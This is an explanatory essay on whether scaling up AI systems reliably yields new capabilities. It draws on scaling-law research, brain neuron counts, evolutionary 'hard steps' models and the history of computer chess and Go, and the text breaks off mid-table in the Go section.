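# Whether Scaling AI Systems Inevitably Produces New Capabilities

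## What it means to say that scale produces new capabilities

Scaling means building larger AI systems and training them on more data with more computation. It has driven much of the progress since 2020 in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and each generation has done things that earlier ones could not. Many forecasts assume that this pattern will hold, so that a system a thousand times larger than today's will have abilities that nobody had to design. Sceptics answer that present methods cannot produce certain abilities at any size, and that each of these will require a new idea, which may take years or decades to find. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because "scaling works" can be a claim about a statistical curve, about what machines will be able to do, or about the pace of the whole field.

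### Training, loss and the scaling law

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training, the process that sets the parameters, as a loop. The parameters start at random values. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, a formula scores the prediction, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given a better score. The loop repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. No person has to label the data, because the correct answer is whatever token comes next in the source text, such as the one after "the cat jumped on the".

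The score is the loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39; at one half it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. Researchers average the loss over text kept out of the training data, so that memorising does not help, and a lower average is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

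Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates these quantities. In its simplest form it is

L = aC^(−k) + E

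where L is the loss, C the compute, and a, k and E are numbers estimated from experiments. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. Everything above E is reducible, and it falls as a power law: multiplying the compute by a given factor always shrinks it in the same proportion. Suppose that k is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million. The curve never quite stops falling, but each further improvement costs far more than the last. A small change in k also makes a very large difference. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite early work on vision, language and audio in which the exponent ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the reducible loss would take some 20,000 times the compute at the first value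 and about seven times at the second.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the 0.05 figure. The team, most of it at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, while the shape of the network hardly mattered. The team's fit had no term for irreducible loss, although they wrote that the trend must level off eventually. If the total loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.7 (their own rough guess), an 11% fall in the total is a 25% fall in the reducible part. The million-fold figure therefore illustrates how power laws behave and is not a measurement of current models.

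Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the compute, they should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Developers went along with this. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each saw about 300 billion tokens. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which adjustments to the parameters get smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. The DeepMind formula gives parameters and data a term each:

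L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

To test it, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter), using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

A better result for the same compute is an example of algorithmic progress, meaning gains that come from method rather than size. In this case it also moved a predicted limit on performance. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their equations contradicted one another at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, because the data grew too slowly for models to reach the loss that the compute curve predicted. They guessed that language models might reach their maximum performance there. Gopher's budget was already about two thirds of that amount. Most of the contradiction disappears when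 data grows in proportion to parameters.

A scaling law also doesn't hold for every model of a given size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. No law appeared with four combinations. One was visible with 64, but it was accurate only with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. The smooth line on a scaling plot describes the best-tuned models, so producing it takes a good deal of engineering effort as well as compute.

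### From loss to ability

A capability is a kind of task that a system can do reliably, such as translating a contract or finding a fault in a program. The dispute over scaling is mostly about whether new capabilities appear as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong version, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls.

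Rushing and Gomez-Lavin regard the weak version as a sound scientific claim, because it would be false if the loss stopped falling while compute kept growing. It has passed at least one demanding test. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) lists this result among the best evidence for the believers. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also call the weak version uninteresting on its own, because people care about the falling loss only for the abilities they think it brings.

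They argue that the strong version cannot be falsified as it stands. Its proponents usually call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and appears sharply and unpredictably. Someone who expects unspecified abilities at unspecified times can never be proven wrong, because if the next model shows nothing new, a later one still might. To make the claim testable, they propose that proponents name the abilities in advance and register the prediction and the test before the model is trained. They add that psychologists trust an intelligence test partly because people's scores on different tests correlate, but nobody has established that the same tests measure any single faculty in a machine.

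The criticism is fair, but it applies only to one way of stating the hypothesis, and not to a forecast that a specific ability will appear by a specific amount of compute. Sceptics have the opposite problem, because a claim that present methods will never do a certain thing, however large the model, can be refuted by one success but cannot be proved by any number of failures at finite sizes. Case histories can therefore refute particular claims of impossibility, but they cannot prove that scale will always produce new capabilities.

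The best-known argument that better text prediction brings new abilities came in 2023 from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, who said that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" (quoted by Rushing and Gomez-Lavin). The argument is that a model first lowers its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, after which its remaining errors fall on words that depend on what the text is about. Patel's essay, written as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, has the believer say that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires an understanding of the gene-centred view of evolution. The argument also holds that memory alone is not enough because the test text is new, so training favours compact general rules over stored examples. Some direct, small-scale evidence comes from researchers who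 trained a model only on written records of Othello games and found inside it a representation of the board that affected which moves it chose.

In Othello, though, the list of moves determines the whole position, whereas ordinary text leaves a great deal out. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) therefore claims only that more text gives a fuller picture of the world if language represents the world more or less completely. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of machines that learn by trial and reward), denies that language does this. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that Patel published in 2025, he said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, the machine models only people and lacks the model of the world that they have.

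Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on other grounds. In "AI scaling myths", a 2024 post on their site AI Snake Oil, they point out that scaling laws measure only how well a model predicts the next word. "Emergence is not governed by any law-like behavior", they write. They grant that larger models have so far brought new abilities but deny that any known regularity guarantees more. If language models mostly learn tasks contained in their training data, then at some point additional data will contain no new tasks and will stop helping. They also warn against extrapolating from past trends. Processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds both rose for decades and then levelled off, with no sign of this in the earlier curves.

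Experiments since then support part of this objection. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, the results were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse, or stayed flat and then jumped. Chinchilla is a small example of the same unevenness. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, though noise may account for some of that. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and acknowledge that better measurement may show that more tasks follow a predictable trend.

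Loss and ability are still connected. Lourie and colleagues, in the 2026 work on small models, rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, provided they learned from the same data. This held across different sizes, training settings and network designs. So on fixed data, loss appears to determine what a model can do, though nobody has a general formula for working out a model's abilities from its loss. Kaplan and colleagues had expected as much in 2020, when they compared loss to economic growth, a smooth total that doesn't show which inventions lie behind it. Further training after the main run complicates the relationship. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that teaching a model to follow instructions can shift its performance substantially with no change in the compute spent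 on the main run.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the scaling laws do not justify predicting any particular ability. Forecasters can still use the record of past cases, though it is weaker evidence than a law.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

The most influential reading of that record is a short essay by Sutton (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin. Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers first built what people knew about the subject into their systems. This helped for a time and then stopped helping, and a simpler method that could use far more computation overtook it. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a research project, the amount available looks fixed, so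 expert knowledge seems the only way forward, but over a few decades it grows enormously. He names search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation.

Sutton's essay compares kinds of method, and someone had to invent the ones that won. It does not argue that one need only make models bigger, though readers often take it that way. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said, "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." Although advocates of scaling cite the essay more than any other text, it does not mention language models, and Sutton now thinks they fit its lesson only in part. They use huge amounts of computation, as the essay recommends, but they also depend on human writing, which is finite. He told Patel that he expects systems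 that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

The essay is limited as evidence because Sutton picked four fields in which the pattern is clear and did not look for ones in which it fails. He also gives no dates, which matters more to a forecaster. "In the long run" included a delay of about 20 years between chess and Go, and an engineer who fully accepted the lesson in 1997 could not have used it to predict when a program would beat the best Go players.

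### Three claims, and what a barrier is

People who say that scale produces new capabilities may mean that scale is sufficient, so that scaling up present methods will produce the ability without any new idea. They may mean that scale is necessary, so that the ability cannot appear below a certain size, whatever else it needs. Or they may mean only that progress will continue, through size, new methods, better hardware or some mixture of these.

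The three claims differ in their evidence and in who holds them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject sufficiency, seeing "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence. One definition they use for that term is AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person. Necessity has fairly good historical support. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recall that the basic methods of deep learning, which language models use, existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with larger datasets and faster chips. But the model size needed for an ability depends on the methods available. Chinchilla, for example, did better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. Patel was betting on continuation in 2023 when he gave a 70% chance that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would produce general intelligence by 2040. Sutskever has denied sufficiency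 but not continuation. The Decoder (2025) quotes him as saying in November 2025 that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

To be useful, a claim that scale is sufficient for an ability must also set a limit on compute. If the ability would appear only at a million times today's compute, scale is sufficient in principle, but a forecaster should still expect to wait for a better method.

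A barrier is a specific ability that someone claims current methods cannot reach, however far developers scale them. The claim must name both the ability and the class of methods, so that it can be proved wrong. "No language model trained only to predict text will reliably multiply ten-digit numbers" qualifies, but "AI lacks real understanding" is too vague. If a new method achieves the ability, that counts against sufficiency for that ability but not against continuation. If the new method came quickly, it is evidence for continuation.

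How suddenly a capability appears matters, as well as whether it appears. Progress is gradual when results improve steadily with scale, so that smaller models' results indicate what larger models will do. It is sudden when results stay near the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. Some researchers think many apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored, and this dispute is largely about arithmetic. A sudden change with scale is also different from a sudden change over time. A steep rise over a tenfold increase in compute takes years if budgets grow slowly and months if they grow fast. A new method can also improve results suddenly over time with no change in scale.

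Two methods that became prominent after the early scaling laws make it harder to isolate the effect of scale, because those laws count only the compute used to train a model to predict text. Test-time compute is computation used while answering a question, for instance to write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests, finds the answer correct. This second method depends on scale in a way that Patel's believer described in 2023. A model that always fails receives no rewards to learn from, but one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts does, and its success rate can climb from there. An ability gained this way requires both a model large enough to succeed occasionally and a training method that reinforces those successes.

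## The human brain and the idea of a threshold of complexity

The idea that a system gains new powers once it is complicated enough is older than machine learning. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design early computers, proposed a version of it in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and that a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of the product as well as instructions for assembling it. This suggests that complexity should fall with each generation, yet living things reproduce, and over time simple organisms have given rise to far more complex ones. Von Neumann concluded that "complication is degenerative below a certain minimum level", and that above this level a machine can build others as complex as itself, or more so. He guessed that the minimum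 was in the millions of simple parts.

Von Neumann's threshold concerned construction and evolution, not thought. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he considered copying alone trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to find the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection can begin. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds that he wanted later generations of machines to become able to solve difficult problems. But he said only that such growth was possible above the threshold if the process was "properly arranged", so enough parts alone did not guarantee it. He also admitted that his concept of complication was vague. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) made the concept precise for one mathematical model and proved that the model has a threshold.

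In the same lectures, von Neumann compared the brain, which he said had about 10 billion neurons, with ENIAC, the largest computer of the time, which had about 20,000 vacuum tubes. He thought engineers might already be close to the most complicated machines they could build without fundamental insights into a theory of information, and he did not suggest that more tubes would close the gap. This was an early claim of a barrier, though he added that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

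Alan Turing (1950) applied a similar idea to minds. When a neutron enters a small atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor), the disturbance it causes dies away. In a pile above the critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea presented to them prompts less than one idea in reply on average. A few are supercritical and may respond with a whole theory. Animal minds seemed clearly subcritical to him. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

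The arithmetic of chain reactions shows how a gradual change could have a sudden effect. Suppose each idea prompts *k* further ideas on average. When *k* is below 1, a single idea eventually leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) ideas, including itself. That is 2 ideas when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

Turing described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim to have shown that minds work like this. He also did not say that a machine would become supercritical by growing. He thought the problem was mainly one of programming, that computers were already fast enough, and that a billion binary digits of storage would probably be enough for a machine to pass as human in a typed conversation. He also placed some people above the threshold and others below it, although their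 brains are of similar size, so something other than size would have to explain the difference.

The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, gave the general idea its best-known form. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". One water molecule is neither liquid nor solid, but a large number of them together can be either. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) collects examples from eight scientists' fields. Anderson's argument is a reason to expect something new from larger systems, but it also implies a limit on what anyone can predict. He held that even scientists who can reduce everything to simple laws cannot reconstruct the universe from them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to forecasts based on scaling laws.

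### Counting neurons

Forecasters looking for a natural example of growth producing new abilities usually cite the human brain. Brain size alone cannot explain human abilities, because elephants and whales have larger brains. For decades, many researchers relied instead on the encephalization quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected for its body size. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal. However, the quotient does not reliably predict cognitive ability in other species. Capuchin monkeys have a much higher quotient than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests.

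In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons instead. Textbooks often said that the human brain has 100 billion of them, but she could find no original source for the figure. She told Muehlhauser (2014), in the interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, that the method her laboratory had developed turns the brain into soup. Researchers dissolve the tissue in detergent, leaving the cell nuclei floating in a known volume of liquid. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stain the DNA and count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. Each cell has one nucleus, so they can calculate the total number of cells from these counts. A second stain then identifies the neurons' nuclei (*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, 2017). The method destroys information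 about where the cells were and how they were connected.

The counts showed that brains of equal size can contain very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times heavier. In primates, the exponent is close to 1, so a brain with ten times the neurons is only 11 times heavier. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh 35 kilograms.

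Herculano-Houzel used the primate rule to predict that a primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms would have 93 billion neurons. Human brains have 86 billion on average, and she concluded that ours is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". Its neurons are packed as densely as those of other primates, and it has more of them because it is bigger. In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she predicts 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

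The primate rule is less accurate for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. It predicted 25 billion cortical neurons in a human-sized brain, but the count was 16 billion. Estimates also vary. The 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each, some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others.

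### From brains to AI

The argument from brains to AI begins with the finding that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of human size. Humans also write, prove theorems and build computers, which no other ape does. More of the same material therefore seems to have been enough to produce new abilities. Artificial neural networks also consist of many copies of a few simple parts, and engineers can increase the number of those parts far more than threefold. Larger networks should therefore be able to do things that smaller ones cannot.

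Herculano-Houzel suggested how a threefold increase could have such a large effect. Because neurons work in combination, ability might grow exponentially with their number and "might even be subject to a thresholding effect". This conjecture needs support, because by her estimate gorillas also have about three times as many neurons as baboons, yet that increase did not lead to writing or computers. Either there is a threshold between gorillas and humans, or something besides the number of neurons changed.

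An early test, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), examined the brain of one adult male African elephant. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser that her group had expected fewer neurons than in a human brain. They found three times as many. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and the team suggested that the elephant needs them partly to control its trunk. The elephant's cortex was twice as heavy as a human's but had a third as many neurons.

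| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 28 billion (predicted) | no count given |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The result refuted the view that the animal with the most neurons is the most intelligent. Herculano-Houzel now considered the number of neurons in the cortex the limiting factor, as long as the cerebellum has enough to support it. Two other researchers, Roth and Dicke, had already singled out cortical neurons in 2005, so the change was not just a way to rescue a failed prediction. But she had no whale counts when she spoke to Muehlhauser, so the claim that humans have the most cortical neurons still lacked an important test. The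 elephant's extra 170 billion neurons did not give it human abilities, so anyone applying the lesson to AI also has to consider where the parts are added.

Specific genes and circuits present another difficulty. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* (2005) reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that the brain's reorganisation was at least as important as its growth. It also describes spindle-shaped neurons, which are more numerous in humans than in other apes and may help people make quick decisions in uncertain situations. Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about a 2013 analysis in which Smaers and Soligo found that most of the variation in primate brain structure was not closely related to overall size. She saw no conflict with her rule, which relates the mass of each structure to its number of neurons, because a structure can grow relative to the others and still fit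 the rule.

That answer preserves the rule but weakens the argument for AI, because a scaled-up primate brain in her sense could still have new wiring. The evidence on how much the wiring changed is mixed. A study by Gabi and colleagues, reported in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), found that the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had not gained a larger share of neurons. Some of the proposed genetic changes would also have acted mainly on size. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (2014) argues that extra copies of one protein segment drove the growth in neuron numbers in monkeys, apes and humans. This would fit the scaling argument, because producing more neurons is less like a new algorithm than connecting them differently.

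### Culture and the aims of evolution

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that humans owe much of their success to knowledge accumulated over many generations, more than any individual could work out alone. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar places have starved where local people, who had the same kind of brain but had also inherited techniques for living there, lived well.

Herculano-Houzel's estimates for extinct species fit this view. From the size of fossil skulls, she estimates that Neanderthals and the earlier *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, a range that includes the modern average. Neither species developed writing or science, and our own had neither for most of its history. Culture may even have made the large brain possible. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that humans have added since an ancestor with an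 orangutan-sized brain require an extra 360. Herculano-Houzel doubts that apes could find that much on a raw diet and thinks cooking, a learned skill, made up the difference. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (2022) describes brain growth as a set of cycles that reinforced one another, some within a lifetime and others across generations. If so, it may be impossible to tell how much of the human advantage came from brain size alone.

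Turing's chain reaction may describe a population better than a single mind. A group will keep gaining knowledge if each generation invents even slightly more skills than it forgets, and will otherwise stay poor in knowledge. A moderate increase in brain size could have moved our ancestors past that threshold. The larger brain would then have been necessary but not sufficient, and its main effects would have taken thousands of years to appear.

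Accumulated culture is more like a language model's training data than its number of parameters. This helps the case for scaling in one way, because a model receives much of humanity's written knowledge during training and does not have to build it up over millennia. But it also makes the human example poor evidence for the effect of size alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has used the gap between chimpanzees and humans to argue that modest changes in a brain can bring very large gains in general ability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that evolution had consistently selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science, so the capacity for technology could rise abruptly once selection began to favour it. AI developers, by contrast, continually test their systems for useful abilities and try to improve them, so they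 are less likely to leave an easy improvement undiscovered for long.

Herculano-Houzel's account of the great apes supports Christiano's premise. In their lineage, energy went into large bodies, while in ours it went into neurons, and no known fossil species had both a gorilla's body and a human's brain. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) examined direct selection on brain size by comparing guppies bred for larger or smaller brains. Relative brain mass differed by more than 15% between the lines, and the number of neurons differed to match. Steady selection brought proportionate change over that range, though the range is too narrow to reveal a distant threshold. If Christiano's reply is correct, it removes a reason to expect sudden jumps in AI, but it does not give a reason to expect progress to stop.

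### Was intelligence likely to evolve at all?

Every version of the argument so far relies on human history, in which growing complexity did lead to intelligence. People can study only a history that produced them, so the human record may be poor evidence of how often this happens. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it is rare. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why intelligence should usually take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually evolved much faster, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do will tend to produce it late.

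Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines a hard step as an essential development that is unlikely to occur in the time available. Rolling two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws of a die but hard with a dozen. The chance that one such step has occurred by time *t* grows roughly in proportion to *t*, and the chance that *n* of them have occurred grows as *t*ⁿ. On the rare planets that complete all the steps within the available time *T*, the last one therefore comes, on average, at

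*T* × *n*/(*n* + 1)

and the average gap between steps is *T*/(*n* + 1). With *T* at 10 billion years, humans arrived at about the halfway point, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate research indicated that the Earth would stay habitable for only about another billion years. That puts our arrival at about five sixths of the available time and implies roughly five steps, though Carter thought that anything from four to eight was reasonable. His six-step list consists of the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and, finally, large-brained humans.

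The formula for the timing of the steps does not include their difficulty. On a planet where all the steps occur, they will be about equally spaced whether the odds against completing them were a thousand to one or a trillion to one. The history of life on Earth could therefore look like steady progress towards intelligence even if life on almost every other planet where it arose never got past bacteria.

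Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had found it hard to explain why humans would arrive so late if their evolution was easy. Mills and colleagues answer that the Earth could not have supported humans for most of its history. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the planet's history to date. Animals and cells with nuclei need much less oxygen, but the Earth lacked even that much for roughly the first half of its history.

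They also argue that a development was not necessarily improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same advance and died out, or the first to succeed may have taken over the available habitat and shut out later ones. Biologists long believed that complex cells had turned free-living bacteria into structures for photosynthesis only once, until they recognised that an amoeba had independently done much the same thing between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three species of the amoeba are known, and if they had died out long ago, they would probably have left no trace. Human intelligence may be a similar case if our species helped to drive Neanderthals to extinction.

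Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model, and they do not think that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Oxygen also explains little of the final stage, because some 400 million years passed between the arrival of breathable air and the appearance of humans. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021), the human brain reached its size mainly because the rapid growth of the foetal brain continued into infancy, through changes to a few regulators of gene activity. The long delay may therefore have come from the scarcity of circumstances in which a large brain was worth the food it consumed, rather than from the difficulty of building one.

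Carter's model and that of Mills and colleagues have different implications for AI. If intelligence required several lucky discoveries, a larger system could remain stuck because it lacked one of them. If intelligence mainly had to wait for the right conditions, enough computation and data might do for AI what oxygen did for life on Earth. Earth's history is the only one available, and it is consistent with both models. Turing pointed out in 1950 that engineers have an advantage over evolution because they are not restricted to random mutations. When they can trace the cause of a weakness, they can probably think of a change that will improve it.

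## Chess and Go

Board games gave engineers an early test of which weaknesses faster computers alone could fix. The rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and human champions provide a standard of comparison. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another program beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Most of the gain in chess came from running a known method on faster hardware. That method failed at Go, where success depended on new methods.

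### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that early success is not evidence that research is on the way to its goal. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree was making "tangible progress" towards a moon flight. Climbing a tree brings a person nearer to the moon but can never get them there. This mistake became known as the first-step fallacy, a name Dreyfus credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

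Dreyfus considered two explanations for the slow progress of AI in the early 1960s. Each advance might be harder than the last, as each gain in speed is for a body approaching the speed of light. Or the field might face a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. He believed the second explanation, and chess was one of his main examples. In October 1960, the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

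His explanation was that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves a program looks ahead. Programmers therefore wrote rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves, but these either threw out some good moves or left too many to examine. People calculate far less, and Simon's own team estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus argued that a player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then counts out particular moves. He thought that digital computers could do only the counting, and that activities that also need this wider awareness would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

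Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess was soon out of date, because in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The next year Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, published a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". The general objection still stood, since beating an amateur could be one more branch of the tree. Answering it would require measuring how fast programs were improving and how far they still had to go.

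### Chess: a known method on faster machines

A chess program chooses its move by searching a tree of possible positions, in which each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on. The program follows the branches to a chosen depth and scores each final position with a formula. The simplest formula adds up the value of the pieces. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player always chooses their best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a search eight plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) has 35⁸ final positions, or about 2.3 trillion.

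Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers developed in the 1950s and 1960s, avoids most of this work. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that a second move would let the opponent win a knight for nothing. It can abandon the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they could only make that move worse. If the program always examines the best moves first, the number of final positions falls from *b*^*d* to about 2*b*^(*d*/2), where *b* is the number of moves per position and *d* is the depth. For eight plies of chess, that is about 3 million. Each extra ply then multiplies the computation by √35, or roughly 6, instead of 35.

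Unlike the rules of thumb that Dreyfus criticised, this shortcut never discards a move that would have changed the result of the search. The search still grows exponentially with depth, so a program needs a much faster computer to look a little further ahead. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who helped to build the chess machine Belle, had versions of Belle play one another at different search depths. An additional ply raised the Elo rating by a little over 200 points on average, and a player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about 76%. The gains shrank with depth, from over 300 points for the fifth ply to about 120 for the ninth.

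These figures made forecasting possible. A sixfold increase in speed is about 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per ply is nearly 80 points per doubling. In 1990 Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who had built the chess computer Deep Thought, described in *Scientific American* a planned successor about a thousand times faster. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which they expected to add about 800 points if the relation between speed and strength continued. That would have put the machine far above Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and they thought it might beat him as early as 1992.

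The successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. The forecast was right about the outcome but five years early, and it seems to have overestimated the gain in strength. Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second, about eight doublings more than Deep Thought, which should have given it a lead of several hundred rating points over Kasparov. Its one-point win suggests a much closer contest, though six games are too few to measure the gap well. The diminishing returns Thompson had found would explain some of the shortfall.

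Besides increasing computation, Hsu's team put specially designed chips into Deep Blue, gave it a far more detailed scoring formula and had grandmasters prepare its openings. But the machine that beat Kasparov still searched a tree with alpha-beta pruning, a method about 40 years old. More computation on a known method was therefore largely sufficient. Simon had correctly predicted that a computer would become the strongest player, but he was wrong about the date by 30 years and, unlike Hsu's team, had no measured trend to extend.

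Dreyfus may also have been right about how people play. Deep Blue reached the champion's level without zeroing in as a person does. It could examine 200 million positions in one second. A person who considers 100 per move would need 50,000 games of 40 moves to examine that many. An account of how humans perform a task does not establish whether a machine can perform it another way.

### Why the same method failed at Go

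In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so even with ideal pruning, searching one ply deeper multiplies the computation by √250, or roughly 16.

| Depth of search | Chess: final positions | Chess: time | Go: final positions | Go: time |
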